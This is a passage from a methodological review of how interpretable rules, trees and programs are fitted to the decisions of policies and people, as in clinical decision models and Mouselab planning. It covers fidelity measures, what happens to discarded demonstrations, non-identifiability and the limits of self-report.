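INTERPOLE requires the researcher to specify the states in advance, and its regions don't show directly which test result led to which decision. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, use a decision tree instead. At each visit the tree receives the new results together with a list of numbers that summarises the patient's history. Each question in the tree gives a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

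p(right) = σ(w · x + b)

Here x contains the new results and the history, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. Each leaf gives the probability of each action, an updated summary of the history, and a prediction of the next results. The tree stays the same across visits, but a reader sees a different set of questions each time because the history changes.

The tree starts with two leaves. The algorithm splits a leaf only if the split improves predictions on data held back from training, and afterwards removes branches that patients rarely reach. To make the questions readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the largest weight in each, so each question tests one input.

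In Pace and colleagues' example, a patient with a shrunken hippocampus (a brain region important for memory) and a dementia score that isn't yet severe gets another scan. A patient whose score is severe at the first visit gets no more scans, because the diagnosis is already clear. They argue that INTERPOLE can't represent this second decision, since it would need separate "no scan" regions for healthy patients and for those with dementia. But a straight line can separate the triangle's mild-impairment corner from the other two, so one "no scan" region can cover both groups. The problem may therefore lie more in how INTERPOLE fitted these data than in the form of its rules.

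Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, give up on a single policy for all situations. Their method generates a new, simple model for every patient at every visit:

P(aₜ = 1 | history, xₜ) = σ(θₜ · xₜ), with θₜ = g(history)

The weights θₜ show how much each of today's results counts towards, say, prescribing an antibiotic. A reader can inspect them directly, but the function g that produces them is a recurrent neural network. The method therefore shows what matters in a given context, but not how the context led to those weights. Another version also gives every past observation an explicit weight, but is slightly less accurate.

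In intensive care data, patients who had received antibiotics the day before were likely to continue receiving them. For those patients, high creatinine, a possible sign of kidney trouble, made continuing less likely. A single set of weights for all patients would obscure such differences.

The table compares the methods by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random case where the doctor acted than to a random case where the doctor didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Deuschel and colleagues collected the figures from their own runs and from the earlier papers.

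| Model | What the reader sees | Ordering brain scans | Prescribing antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | Regions in a space of beliefs | 0.60 or 0.44 | 0.65 |
| POETREE | A tree that changes between visits | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | Weights for each patient and visit | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | One set of weights for everyone | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent neural network | Nothing readable | 0.72 | 0.83 |

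Hüyük and colleagues reported a score of 0.60 for INTERPOLE on the brain-scan task, but Pace and colleagues got 0.44 when they ran it themselves. Plain logistic regression did better on this task than both INTERPOLE and POETREE, so those two models' more elaborate accounts of how doctors order scans rest on weak predictions. The antibiotics data are a better reason to model context.

### Whose decisions are these?

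None of these three models describes an individual clinician. Hüyük and colleagues used records of 1,737 patients from an Alzheimer's research database and treated every decision as the work of one agent. Pace and colleagues likewise fitted one "physician-agent" to 1,625 patients from the same database and to 4,222 intensive care patients. The "context" in Contextualized Policy Recovery is the patient's history, not the doctor's identity.

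Pooling doctors' decisions can produce a policy that no doctor follows. If half the doctors always order a scan and the other half never do, the single policy that fits best is to order one half the time. Pooling also makes unusual cases harder to interpret. INTERPOLE flagged 6.5 percent of patients as having had a scan later than the typical policy recommends, and POETREE 6.7 percent. Some of these delays may be oversights and others may come from doctors who consistently order scans later than their colleagues, but the models can't be used to distinguish the two.

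Contextualized Policy Recovery could probably be extended to individuals. When Deuschel and colleagues added each patient's age and gender as fixed background facts, the AUROC for brain scans rose from 0.72 to 0.76. If the records identified the clinician, researchers could add the clinician's identity in the same way, and a clinician with few recorded decisions would still benefit from what the model had learned from others. It isn't clear how many decisions each clinician would need. Deuschel and colleagues tested whether the method recovers the true weights in simulations that by default used 3,000 decisions (200 sequences of 15), more than 20 times what one Mouselab player provides.

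Some tasks do supply that much data. In a 1992 flight simulator study, Sammut and colleagues learned separate decision trees for each pilot. Flying requires constant small adjustments, so one person can produce many examples in a short time.

### What sets one agent apart

A rule can also describe an individual by contrast with others, as the temporal formulas of Lequen do. One of his tasks has an agent walk towards a gate to tighten some nuts, passing spanners on the way. One agent picks up every spanner, another takes only as many as it needs, and a third takes one and hurries on. The formula for the first agent is

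∀x ∈ Spanner. ♢ carrying(x)

which means that the agent carries every spanner at some point.

The search needs very few examples to find these formulas. For each of the three sandwich-making planners, one training task was enough to find a formula that correctly classified every run in 20 new tasks. However, each search returned many formulas, and Lequen reports only the one that did best on those new tasks. Someone with only the training task wouldn't know which formula that was.

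The agents were also planners that Lequen wrote by hand, each following a clear and consistent pattern. People are less consistent, and although his solver tolerates some noise, he didn't test it on human behaviour.

A formula that separates one person from a group is also not a full description of how that person plans. If everyone in the group looks at the end nodes first, the formula need not mention end nodes, even though they are central to the person's planning. It might mention only that the person opens twins together. That could be just what a coach needs, but it isn't enough to reproduce the person's planning.

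### Programs for one person's behaviour

Language models offer another way to work with little data, because they can propose plausible rules before seeing many decisions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROTE, which has a language model write many short Python programs that might explain an agent's actions so far. ROTE then weights the programs in nearly the same way as LPP scores its rules, but the language model replaces LPP's search through a fixed vocabulary. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, so one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out.

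In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. Two programs fit this action, one that tidies the toys into the bedroom and one that puts them on chairs in the living room, and both keep substantial weight. When the robot puts the toy on a chair, the weight shifts to the second program, which then predicts what the robot will do with the next toy.

Jha and colleagues also recorded people moving around a grid world with coloured blocks, and asked other people to predict their behaviour. ROTE's predictions were about as accurate as those of the human observers. This is among the clearest evidence that a program can predict one person's behaviour from a short record. But ROTE combines several weighted programs to make a prediction, so the accuracy is not that of any single rule a reader could inspect. The method also depends on the language model generating the right kind of program, which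 is less likely for an unusual habit.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) worked with even less data, one wrong answer at a time. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The method starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly. Given a person's wrong answer, a language model suggests small edits to the program, and the method keeps every edited program that produces exactly that answer.

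It found at least one such program for 49.1 percent of 7,402 wrong attempts. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, it covered about twice as many attempts as an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes. In one case, the correct program looked for the least common colour, and the edited version always used green.

The programs suggest how people go wrong. On the puzzles with handwritten solutions, they were on average 19.1 percent shorter than the correct programs. Editing tends to shorten programs anyway, but the same procedure run with correct answers shortened them by only 5.2 percent. In about a fifth of the explained attempts, the program worked for some but not all of the example pairs. In another 1.7 percent, it worked for every example, so the person may have found a reasonable rule that the puzzle's author didn't intend.

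The language model had already seen the answer it was trying to explain, so the 49.1 percent doesn't measure prediction. For a typical wrong answer, the method found two different programs, and one answer can't show which the person had in mind. LeGris and colleagues describe only the final rule, not how the person arrived at it, and they fit each answer separately. To get a rule for a person, someone would have to check whether the same kind of mistake recurs across that person's puzzles.

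Programs can also be used to compare whole populations. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise programs, to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The researchers interpreted the simplest programs that fit well instead of the best-fitting ones, and they treat these simpler programs as hypotheses about how the players decide.

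People's own words can add to a short record of their choices. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, the unit was a pair of participants choosing parking spots together. For the first block of the experiment, a language model received the messages each pair had exchanged before the task and wrote programs for the pair's strategy. The prompt included annotators' programs for other pairs but not for the pair in question, so the model couldn't copy it. The model's programs were modestly more consistent with the pairs' choices than the annotators' programs were, scoring 0.36 in the first block and 0.61 in the second. These scores average all five programs written for each pair, so the model's small advantage doesn't depend on picking its best one.

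## How closely does the rule match the policy it came from?

Anyone who uses a rule to inspect a policy needs to know how often the two make the same choices and where they differ. Researchers measure this match, called fidelity, by counting matching choices, comparing scores, or calculating how probable the policy's choices are under the rule. These measures can give very different results for the same rule, so a figure such as 84 percent means little unless we know which measure produced it.

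### Two rules with the same score

Here are two rules for the planning task with increasing variance:

- Any order: inspect final nodes in any order until a 48 appears.
- Sibling by sibling: inspect final nodes until a 48 appears, but always open a node's twin before moving to another branch.

All end nodes draw their rewards from the same four values, so the order in which the player opens them doesn't affect how soon a 48 turns up. Under either rule, the chance of finding one is 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 0.82. The player makes each further click only if no earlier click revealed a 48, so the average number of clicks is 1 + 3/4 + (3/4)² + … + (3/4)⁵ ≈ 3.3. Both rules score about 39.7 points per round.

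The sibling rule and a player who picks at random among the hidden end nodes differ from the second click onwards. At that click, one end node is open and five are hidden, and only one of the five is the open node's twin. The rule always requires the twin, but the random player opens it only one time in five.

Suppose a policy follows the sibling rule exactly, and an algorithm returns a faulty description of it. The description might be the any-order rule, or it might keep the pairs but omit the stopping condition, so that a player following it opens all six ends in every round. The table shows how these two descriptions score on four measures, counting the decision to stop as a choice.

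| Measure | Any order until a 48 | Sibling by sibling, all six ends |
|---|---|---|
| Return ratio | 100% | 93% |
| Share of the policy's choices that the rule allows | 100% | 82% |
| Share of the rule's choices that the policy allows | 77% | 61% |
| Probability of a typical round under the rule, relative to the correct rule | about 1/5 | 0 in three rounds out of four |

(A random-order player can leave several pairs half open, which never happens under the policy. For those cases, the third row counts finishing any of the pairs as allowed.)

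In the first two rows, the any-order rule scores the same as the policy and allows everything the policy does, since the policy's sibling-by-sibling order is one of those the rule permits. The mismatch appears only when we simulate the rule and check its choices against the policy.

The last row uses likelihood, the measure by which LPP chooses between rules. For the second click, the any-order rule gives the twin a probability of 1/5, whereas the correct rule gives it 1. Such differences multiply, so after five rounds the policy's clicks are typically about 4,000 times as probable under the correct rule. But without an allowance for errors, a rule that is wrong only about when to stop gets a likelihood of zero, the same as one that is wrong about everything.

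### Counting matching choices

The simplest measure is the share of states in which the rule and the policy choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal measured it for their drones on 20,000 recorded choices kept out of the training data. Trees 10 questions deep agreed with the networks 91.2 percent of the time, trees 15 deep 97.9 percent, and trees 20 deep 98.3 percent.

An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so 97.9 percent agreement can still leave about four differing moves per drone. Sixty-eight percent of these disagreements came in crowded areas with at least three other drones in communication range. Only 7 percent came when another drone was close enough that a collision was likely soon, so the collision rates were almost the same for trees and networks. The chance of reaching all three targets in time differed more, at 43.8 percent for the model built from the trees and 48.2 percent for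 the networks.

Checking only whether a rule allows the policy's choices favours vague rules, because a rule that allows more actions is more likely to include the chosen one. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore checked Human-Interpret's descriptions in both directions. They simulated 10,000 rounds with each group's fitted model and measured the share of choices the description allowed, then simulated 10,000 rounds with the description and measured the share of choices that agreed with the model. The two shares averaged 84 percent across all descriptions, or 86 percent when larger groups counted for more.

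The average can still be above one half when the match in one direction is poor. The description "click at random or stop" had an agreement of 0.53. It allows any choice, so its share in the first direction should be 1.0, which puts the share in the other direction at only about 0.06. Random clicking almost never matched what the model would have done.

If the policy follows the sibling-by-sibling rule from the planning task and the description gives the any-order rule, the two shares are 100 and 77 percent, which average 88 percent. A description can therefore exceed Human-Interpret's average of 84 percent while missing the one habit that distinguishes the strategy.

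For policies that rank their actions, researchers also use top-k agreement, the share of states in which the rule's choice is among the policy's k highest-ranked actions. The power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds matched the network's first choice in 78.3 percent of test states and one of its top three in 99.9 percent. Although the network can choose from 219 actions, two dominate its choices, so a tree that mostly recommends those two will usually match one of the top three. Top-three agreement also counts the network's third choice as a success even when the network scores its first choice much higher.

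The 78.3 percent agreement also needs a baseline. One leaf covers 89.6 percent of the samples, so the other 99 can contribute at most 10.4 points. If the test states resemble those samples, a tree that always recommended the large leaf's action would match the network's first choice at least 68 percent of the time. Most of the agreement therefore comes from one action that the network usually ranks first, and the figure is weak evidence of how well the tree captures the states where the network prefers another action.

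### What the score leaves out

The return ratio compares average scores rather than choices. Skirzyński and colleagues report the scores below in the AI-Interpret paper. For each environment, the last column gives the share of demonstrations the rules were based on, averaged over runs with different amounts of data.

| Environment | Optimal policy | Rule | Return ratio | Demonstrations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
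| Increasing variance | 39.97 | 39.17 | 98% | 84% |
| Decreasing variance | 30.14 | 28.47 | 94% | 53% |
| Constant variance | 9.33 | 7.03 | 75% | 52% |

Skirzyński and colleagues write that all three rules perform "almost as well" as the optimal policy. That is fair for the first two, but the third loses a quarter of the score. AI-Interpret would have accepted an even lower score, since it subtracts a tolerance of 0.025 from the minimum ratio of 0.7, so a rule for a fourth environment passed with 69.8 percent.

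The same ratio can also mean different things in different environments. Opening all 12 nodes earns more than three-quarters of the optimal score with increasing variance, but only about 35 percent (3.3 points) with constant variance. Reaching 75 percent therefore requires some real planning in the constant environment but hardly any in the increasing one.

The rule for decreasing variance has a return ratio of 94 percent, although it omits a stopping condition that the optimal policy follows. Under this rule, the player opens all three first-step nodes and then moves. The best of the three is worth 31.5 points on average, and the clicks subtract 3, leaving 28.5, almost exactly the reported score. The optimal policy stops opening first-step nodes once a 48 has appeared, because opening another can at best reveal a second 48. Adding "until you find a 48" to the rule would reduce the average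 number of clicks from 3 to 2.3.

Skirzyński and colleagues summarise the rule for increasing variance as inspecting third-step nodes until a 48 appears. Most readers will remember this summary, but it differs slightly from the rule that AI-Interpret found. A player who followed the summary exactly would score 39.7, whereas the reported score is 39.17. The difference probably comes from the wording of a question in the published flowcharts, "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" Once all six ends are open, the highest level with hidden nodes is the second step, so a player who has found no 48 has to open the whole tree. This happens in 18 percent of rounds. The six extra clicks lower the score by an average of 1.07 points per round, and the information they reveal raises it by 0.55, which gives the reported 39.17. The optimal policy, in contrast, opens middle nodes only until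 one path is ahead.

Getting the same rule on every run also doesn't show that the rule matches the policy closely. With eight rounds of demonstrations from the constant environment, AI-Interpret produced a different rule in each of ten runs, averaging 90.9 percent of the optimal score. With 64 rounds, it produced the same rule every time, which scored 75.1 percent.

A rule can even earn more reward than the policy it imitates. The power-grid tree earned 23 percent more than its network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is partly because the tree always takes the same action in a given state, whereas the network, whose training had not fully converged, sometimes picks a worse one at random. The extra reward is useful to an operator, but the return ratio of 1.23 also shows that the tree and the network behave differently.

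The tree and the network also seem to rely on different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time to see which inputs mattered most. For the network, it was the load on a particular power line. For the tree, it was which of a substation's connection points a piece of equipment was attached to. Such tests are less reliable when inputs are correlated, as they are likely to be in a power grid. Still, someone who read the tree to learn the network's criteria could easily get them wrong.

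Two trees that match the network equally well can also score differently. In the wind-farm study, Bruninx and colleagues fitted decision trees two and three questions deep. Both trees' power settings differed from the network's by an average of 21 percent of the farm's capacity. But the shallower tree led to costs of €1.21 per megawatt of capacity in each 15-minute period, and the deeper one to €0.75. The average error weights every moment equally, while the cost of an error depends on the price at that moment.

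### Which states count?

Agreement also depends on whether the policy or the rule produced the states. In the first table, the rule that never stops early matches the policy's choice in 82 percent of the states the policy reached, but in only 61 percent of the states the rule reached. The policy stops when it finds a 48, so the round ends after one disagreement. The rule keeps clicking, and every click after the 48 is a disagreement. Recordings of the policy contain none of those later states, so a test on them counts the mistake only once.

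Human-Interpret's Strategy 6, which opens all the end nodes in pairs, had a two-way agreement of 0.73. Omitting the stopping condition "until a 48 appears" would by itself produce an agreement of 0.72. The result is consistent with that omission, though other mismatches could also produce it.

The same problem affects distilled controllers. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) examines controllers trained to imitate a teacher in a game and a conveyor simulation. A controller chose the teacher's action in 98.4 percent of the states from the teacher's own play, but less often in the states it reached itself. If time passes before it decides, it repeats its last action and drifts into positions the teacher never produced. Retraining on the states it had reached, as in DAgger, reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it. Part of the improvement may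 have come from training on more data.

A rule that matches a policy in every reachable state may not match it if the task changes. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes a set of policies that behaved identically when an agent had five jobs to complete. With six to ten jobs, their success rates differed. The researchers then combined the policies into one that allows any action at least one of them would choose. The combined policy always left a way to complete every job, so a set of equally good policies can contain useful information that any one of them lacks.

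In the increasing-variance version of Mouselab-MDP, the rules "open end nodes until a 48 appears" and "open nodes that could hide a 48 until one appears" produce exactly the same clicks. In the decreasing-variance version, a player following the first rule loses about 2.4 points per round, while a player following the second scores about 29.2. So an inspector who wants to know how a policy or person would act in a different environment has to test them in it.

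### Why some policies don't fit into a small rule

A rule can match a policy poorly even when the algorithm that produced it works well, because some policies have no short description. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies conditions under which a policy can be compressed. If the best action changes in a regular way, for example by switching once when some quantity passes a threshold, a few boundaries are enough to describe the policy, even in a large problem. The paper also proves that some decision problems don't allow this kind of compression.

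Ringer and Tokic found similar differences in practice. Their trees for Mountain Car never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when the limit was 2,048. For the simulated running and walking tasks, however, they think even 1,024 leaves were probably too few.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a decision tree may become large. Storm is a program that computes policies for systems with random elements. In one example, a player picks fruit of several types, and the tree for Storm's policy had 15 layers. This was partly because the tree lacked the right tests, and partly because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions. A tree has to reproduce those choices even though they follow no pattern. Solving only one of these problems wasn't enough, so the researchers added tests for which type had the most fruit left, then searched for any policy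 that met the goal and fitted into a small tree. Within a minute they found one that picks the type with the most fruit left.

This is a good rule for playing the game, but it describes a new policy, not the one Storm computed. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that imitation can do worse than such a search because a small tree uses its few questions ineffectively when copying a complex policy.

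Rules can match the same policy more closely when they use better features. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with the networks 78.2 percent of the time when they used only the drones' raw sensor readings. Features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range raised agreement to 97.9 percent at the same tree depth.

Some of the mismatch may also remain even when the model doesn't have to be readable. Bruninx and colleagues fitted LightGBM, a black-box model, to the wind-farm network's choices. It explained 72 percent of the variation in those choices, compared with 61 percent for the model with 15 charts. This suggests that making the model readable reduced the explained variation by 11 percentage points, and that the 28 points LightGBM also missed would have been hard to capture even without that requirement.

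### What disappears with the discarded demonstrations

AI-Interpret produces short rules by leaving out demonstrations that are hard to describe. On average, it used 59 percent of the demonstrations in its benchmark tests, and Human-Interpret used 67 percent of those its fitted models generated. The decision trees in the benchmark tests had 2.75 nodes on average, and the largest had eight.

Rare situations are the most likely to go. Before the search begins, AI-Interpret drops every cluster that contains less than 2.5 percent of the demonstrations. With about 300 demonstrations, that means any kind of situation that came up seven times or fewer. It then ranks the remaining clusters by the value

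V(C) = P(LPP(C) | C) × |C| / |D|

The first factor is the posterior probability of the best rule LPP finds for cluster C. The second is the cluster's share of all demonstrations. So if two clusters are equally easy to describe, the algorithm drops the rarer one first.

The number of clusters also affects how much is lost when one is dropped. The AI-Interpret experiments used 18 or 23 clusters. Human-Interpret used four, so dropping one removes a quarter of a group's demonstrations on average, and these may include ordinary choices as well as awkward ones.

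Discarding situations doesn't inflate the published agreement figures. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the 84 percent on newly simulated rounds, which include the kinds of situations the algorithm had dropped. The return ratio also comes from complete rounds. But neither figure shows which situations the rule fails in.

Skirzyński and colleagues give the example of a policy for trading on a market. Because markets are brittle, the recordings may include some rare, local behaviour that the predicates can't capture. Dropping it lets LPP find a rule. But a supervisor would probably most want to know how the policy behaves in unusual markets.

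### Does a usable rule have to leave something out?

The argument for discarding demonstrations is that any rule people can use has to omit something. Nobody could follow a table of every belief state, and a rule that included every exception would soon be as hard to use. Skirzyński and colleagues say AI-Interpret is meant to capture the essence of a policy, and they argue that it doesn't need to capture some idiosyncratic or complicated demonstrations.

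For teaching, this is a good argument when the omissions lose few points. With increasing variance, a player who opens end nodes until a 48 appears, and never breaks ties, scores only about 0.3 points per round less than the optimal policy. A learner who made one needless click every three rounds while trying to remember the tie-breaking procedure would gain nothing from it. The argument is weaker with constant variance, where the rule loses 2.3 of 9.3 points. A longer rule might be worth the effort there if people could follow it.

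Even for teaching, an average score is not enough when rare mistakes are dangerous. In one test episode, the power-grid tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 1.2 times its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that a high total reward does not rule out unsafe moments.

The number of points a rule loses is the wrong test of how well it describes a person's planning. Someone who has opened all six ends without finding a 48 might work backward, guess, or open everything else, and their choice makes little difference to their score. But the obvious strategy no longer applies at that point, so the choice may reveal more about how they plan than the rounds in which they find a 48 on the second click.

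A description also has to be selective, but it can include the limits of where it applies. AI-Interpret's formulas give an answer for every belief state, including those whose demonstrations the algorithm discarded, without marking the answers for those states as less reliable. A reader of the rule for increasing variance could conclude that the policy opens the whole tree whenever it finds no 48.

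AI-Interpret could prevent this using information it already has, by printing the rule with a list of the clusters it dropped, including the size of each and one example. The rule would stay just as short, and an inspector could see which situations to examine separately.

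## Does the rule describe how the person decides?

Human-Interpret's description "do not click" matched its group's model perfectly, but the people in that group did click. Each round contains one decision to stop, and stopping made up 46 percent of the group's planning steps, so these people clicked on about 1.2 nodes per round on average. They may have clicked on none in many rounds and on several in the others.

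Skirzyński and colleagues measure how well a description fits the people in its group by comparing two averages:

fit = (average probability of people's steps under the description) / (average probability if every step had followed the description)

| Description | Fidelity to the group's model | Share of people's steps that agree | Fit to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open end nodes until a 48 appears | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
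| The same, but finishing each pair of twins first | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Don't click | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Open all end nodes in pairs | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Click at random or stop | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In every row, the fit is within 0.05 of the square of the agreement, probably because of the allowance for errors. If 46 percent of steps follow a rule, the error model gives each of those steps a probability of about 0.46 instead of 1. Together they contribute about 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21 to the fit, and the steps that break the rule add a little more.

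The average fit across all groups was 70 percent, which by the same reasoning means roughly five steps in six agreed with their description. It was 66 percent when larger groups counted for more, and 62 percent without the random-clicking description. The plain probability of each step, which doesn't reward such vague descriptions, averaged 0.31 under the automatic descriptions, about three times as high as under random clicking, and 0.43 under the 79 strategies on the manual list. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the fit on the same clicks they had used to form the groups and prune the descriptions, so it may be lower for new rounds.

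### A formula can match a judge without showing how the judge thinks

Better grouping could raise these figures, but even a perfect fit would not settle whether the rule describes how the person decides. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, raised this question about psychologists who assess people from test scores. He described each judge by a weighted sum, J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ, where the X's are the scores and the A's are weights chosen to match the judge's ratings as closely as possible.

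Such formulas can match a person's judgments very closely. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated them again several days later. The formula's correlation with the judge's ratings was 0.95, higher than the 0.88 correlation between the judge's two sets of ratings. For another judge, about 18 percent of the variation remained unexplained even after Hoffman allowed for the judge's inconsistency.

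Hoffman nevertheless warned that even perfect prediction would not mean that anyone had "discovered" the mental process. In his example, the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts a judge's ratings with 95 percent accuracy. The formula X + Y predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². No one can tell from the ratings whether the judge added two numbers or did something more roundabout.

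He called such a formula "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. Although the formula is correct for both minerals, it can't be used to tell them apart.

### Different rules, same choices

Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data can determine which of several explanations is true. It also affects rules that seem to describe very different ways of thinking.

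Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared two kinds of rule on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges. One, the matching heuristic, checks a few details of a case, such as whether the offence was especially serious, in a fixed order. It predicts a harsh sentence at the first warning sign and a mild one if there are none. The other weighs the details against each other, so a reassuring detail can make up for a worrying one. The matching heuristic fitted the judges' decisions nearly as well, though it used only a fraction of the information.

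Different ways of deciding can lead to identical decisions. Suppose one judge reads three details in order, stopping to sentence harshly at the first warning sign. Another reads all three, gives a point for each warning sign, and sentences harshly at one point or more. They will pass the same sentence in every possible case. Only a record of what each judge read could distinguish their methods, and a court archive doesn't contain one.

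Leiser and Schatzberg accept a good fit as evidence for a model only if the model fits clearly better than reasonable rivals of similar complexity. They tested their models on cases held back from the fitting, which guards against rules that fit only the cases they were built from. But they couldn't work out how the judges weighed fines, licence suspensions and prison against each other, so they gave all three equal weight. Both models therefore predicted a measure of severity that the judges may not have used.

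A method can also predict a person's decisions well while estimating their beliefs badly. Hüyük and colleagues tested INTERPOLE and a second method on a simulated doctor whose true beliefs they knew. The two methods predicted when the doctor would stop testing about equally well, with average errors of 5.38 for INTERPOLE and 5.42 for the other. But the second method's estimates of the doctor's beliefs were more than 40 times further from the truth than INTERPOLE's, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

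Nobody can run that comparison on the real Alzheimer's records, because they don't contain the doctors' beliefs. Hüyük and colleagues say that INTERPOLE describes how a person is effectively behaving, and they don't claim that it identifies the person's real intentions. Their estimate that 19 percent of the brain scans may have been unnecessary has the same limitation, because it depends on how much each scan would have changed beliefs that the method inferred.

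### What a record of the search adds

Recording what people look at can rule out explanations that fit their final choices. In Mouselab-MDP, one player may find a reward of 48 with the first click and go straight to it, while another clicks all 12 nodes and then takes the same path. Only their clicks show that they planned differently.

Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, distinguish "as-if" models, which only have to predict choices, from process models, which must also describe the steps that lead to them. A single choice between gambles can fit several theories. One is the priority heuristic, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. If it is correct, people should look at a gamble's worst outcome more often, and for longer, than at its best. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen recorded which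 boxes people opened in a version of Mouselab, and the results were largely inconsistent with the heuristic's predictions.

Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues cite a similar finding about prospect theory, a well-known account of how people weigh gains and losses. Glöckner and Herbold found that the theory predicted people's choices well, but they rejected its assumptions about how people make those choices.

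Rules for Mouselab-MDP have an advantage over Hoffman's formulas because they predict the search itself. But different rules can still predict the same clicks, which is a version of the X + Y problem. Suppose one player stops at a 48 because no reward can be higher, and another stops at any reward above 40. With increasing variance, 48 is the only reward above 40, so both players will stop at the same moment in every round. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the task, for example by announcing that end nodes may now hide a 96. The first player should then continue after finding a 48, while the second should still stop.

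A click also shows only that someone opened a node, not what they did with the number. The mouse's path, which a log of only the final click would omit, can add a little information. In an experiment that Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describe, people who chose the riskier of two gains tended to move the mouse slightly towards the safer one first.

The display also limits which decision criteria a study can reveal. In another method, active information search, people receive a bare description of a problem and have to ask for anything else they want to know. They often don't ask about probabilities, and instead look for ways to control what happens. A conventional grid of outcomes and probabilities could not have revealed this, because people can't look up anything else in it. Mouselab-MDP lets people look up only the rewards of the nodes, so it is useful for studying the order in which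 they do so but poorly suited to finding out what else they would have wanted to know.

### Why asking the person doesn't settle it

One way to check a rule is to show it to the person or ask them how they decide. Their answer is useful evidence, but if it disagrees with the rule, either could be wrong.

Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had mattered. He compared the points with weights calculated from the judges' ratings:

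wᵢ = βᵢ rᵢ / R²

βᵢ is the weight of item i in the best-fitting formula, rᵢ is the item's correlation with the ratings, and R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the formula predicts. The calculated weights add up to 1, so they are easy to compare with shares of 100 points. The judge whose ratings the formula predicted almost perfectly gave points that differed noticeably from the calculated weights for three of the nine items, while the points from the judge with less predictable ratings matched them closely. We can therefore infer little from a formula's accuracy about whether the person will recognise it.

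A psychologist in a related study reported looking for patterns, with some test scores mattering only in pairs. Hoffman describes a formula based on this account that correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That is possible, but weighted sums can also imitate many other ways of combining information, and the formula may have misrepresented what the psychologist meant. Hoffman also cautions against drawing conclusions from one person.

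People can also give sincere reasons that can't be true. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers secretly changed the outcome of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Others may be unwilling to answer. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare their models with the traffic judges' own accounts, but both judges declined to discuss how they decide. In the planning experiment, people who had received feedback on every click might simply have repeated what the feedback taught them.

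Asking people to think aloud while they decide avoids some of these problems, because they don't have to reconstruct their reasons afterwards. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* compared such reports with a computer's record of what people looked up. Talking affected how long people took, but not how much they looked up, in what pattern, or how accurate their judgments were. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues add that researchers should not ask people to explain their thoughts, and should check what people say against what they do.

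### Predicting, giving reasons and explaining

Wang separates three claims that researchers often treat as one. The paper is about language models that give accounts of human decisions, but the distinction applies equally to logical rules. The table applies it to the rule "finish each pair of twins before moving on".

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for the twins rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule predicts decisions | Accurate predictions for choices not used to build it | It predicts a person's clicks in new rounds |
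| The rule gives a plausible reason | Readers find the account sensible | Experts agree that people like to finish one branch at a time |
| The rule explains decisions | A test that the rule should pass and rival accounts should fail | The person still opens the twin when another end node is closer |

A system can meet the first two standards without meeting the third if one part predicts the choice from surface patterns and another attaches a sensible reason to that prediction. Wang discusses *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, in which a model reasons about gambles while predicting what people will choose. The reasoning may mention loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. To show that loss aversion explains the choices, researchers would have to present gambles where loss aversion and a general dislike of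 risk predict different choices, or describe the same outcomes as gains in one case and losses in another.

Wang asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to meet four requirements:

- State exactly what the account is about, such as a preference, a rule or what people attend to.
- Show that weaker accounts would fail the same test.
- Choose evidence that suits the target. Eye movements, for instance, are relevant to a claim about attention but may be useless for one about moral judgment.
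- Limit the claim to the task and the people tested.

By this standard, Human-Interpret's descriptions are good hypotheses about the order in which people look things up. They are weaker as claims about people's reasons, because nobody has tested them against other descriptions that predict the same clicks.

### Is prediction enough?

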